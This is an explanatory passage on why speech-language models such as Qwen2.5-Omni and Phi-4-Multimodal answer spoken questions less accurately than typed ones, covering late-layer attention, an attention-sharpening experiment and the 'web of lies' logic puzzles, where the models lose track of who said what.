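Attention is the step in which a position draws information from earlier positions, giving each a weight. Just before answering, Qwen2.5-Omni spreads these weights much more widely over speech than over text. In a typical comparison for the last six layers, 90% of the attention covers nearly four times as many positions for speech as for text. Perhaps the words are present in the middle layers, but the late layers spread their attention over them too widely.

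Hsu and colleagues tested this by editing the weights on the speech positions and leaving everything else alone:

> new weight = old weight^(1/0.6), rescaled so that the total on the speech stays the same

The edit shifts attention further towards the positions that already receive the most, so a 60 to 40 split between two positions becomes about 66 to 34. The researchers asked for the answers as the codes X and Y and measured the gap between the two codes' scores. The edit widened the gap in all four versions of the test, but the same edit in the middle layers had no consistent effect.

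The late layers' attention to the speech affects the answer, but the effect was tiny, between 0.008 and 0.033 on the model's raw scores. A larger gap between the codes' scores shows only a stronger preference for one code, which may be the wrong one. The model's choices also shifted when the researchers swapped the codes. Nobody has shown that sharper attention improves the answers.

Speeding up the recordings by a fifth did change answers. In one comparison, it corrected the answers to 113 of the 233 questions that the model had got right only when they were typed. But overall accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, so at least about 90 other answers must have gone from right to wrong. Each question had two possible answers, and many of the changes seem to have occurred where the model gave both similar probabilities, so that a small change in the audio could switch its answer.

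The middle layers may still contain a transcript, but finding one wouldn't tell us how well the model will answer. The result also holds only for questions about wording. On MMSU, a test where stress, pauses or background sound can matter, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34 points higher with the recording than with text alone. Hsu and colleagues attribute part of that gain to answer formatting, but a model with only a transcript could hardly gain so much.

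### Who says that whom is lying

Most of the BBH gap comes from one task, "web of lies". Each puzzle is a chain of statements about several people, such as "Alexis tells the truth. Shenna says Alexis tells the truth", followed by a question about whether the last person tells the truth. Guessing scores about 50%. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning*, found that Qwen2.5-Omni solved 86.8% of these puzzles when they were typed and 52.8% when they were spoken. Phi-4-Multimodal dropped from 91.6% to 50.8%.

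To test whether misheard names could explain the errors, the researchers replaced every name in the typed puzzles with a random string. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell by only 3.6 points, and they conclude that the models recognise the speech well enough but lose track of who said what. However, the control differs from mishearing because a typed string can stand for the same person throughout. A spoken "Ka" might be recognised as "Cass" in one sentence and "car" in the next, so the two sentences would no longer appear to refer to the same person.

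Asking the models to list the people and their claims before answering raised accuracy on the spoken puzzles to 69.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 75.2% for Phi-4-Multimodal. In one solution, Qwen2.5-Omni wrote "Cass" for "Ka" and "Ignatia" for "Inga", used those names consistently and got the answer right. Much of the information it needed was evidently in its internal states, but it had to write the words down to use that information properly.

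Phi-4-Multimodal may do worse on spoken puzzles than on typed ones simply because it rarely writes out its reasoning for them. It wrote out its reasoning for typed puzzles, but 97% of its answers to spoken ones were under 30 characters long. A model will do worse when it skips this step, however good its internal transcript is.
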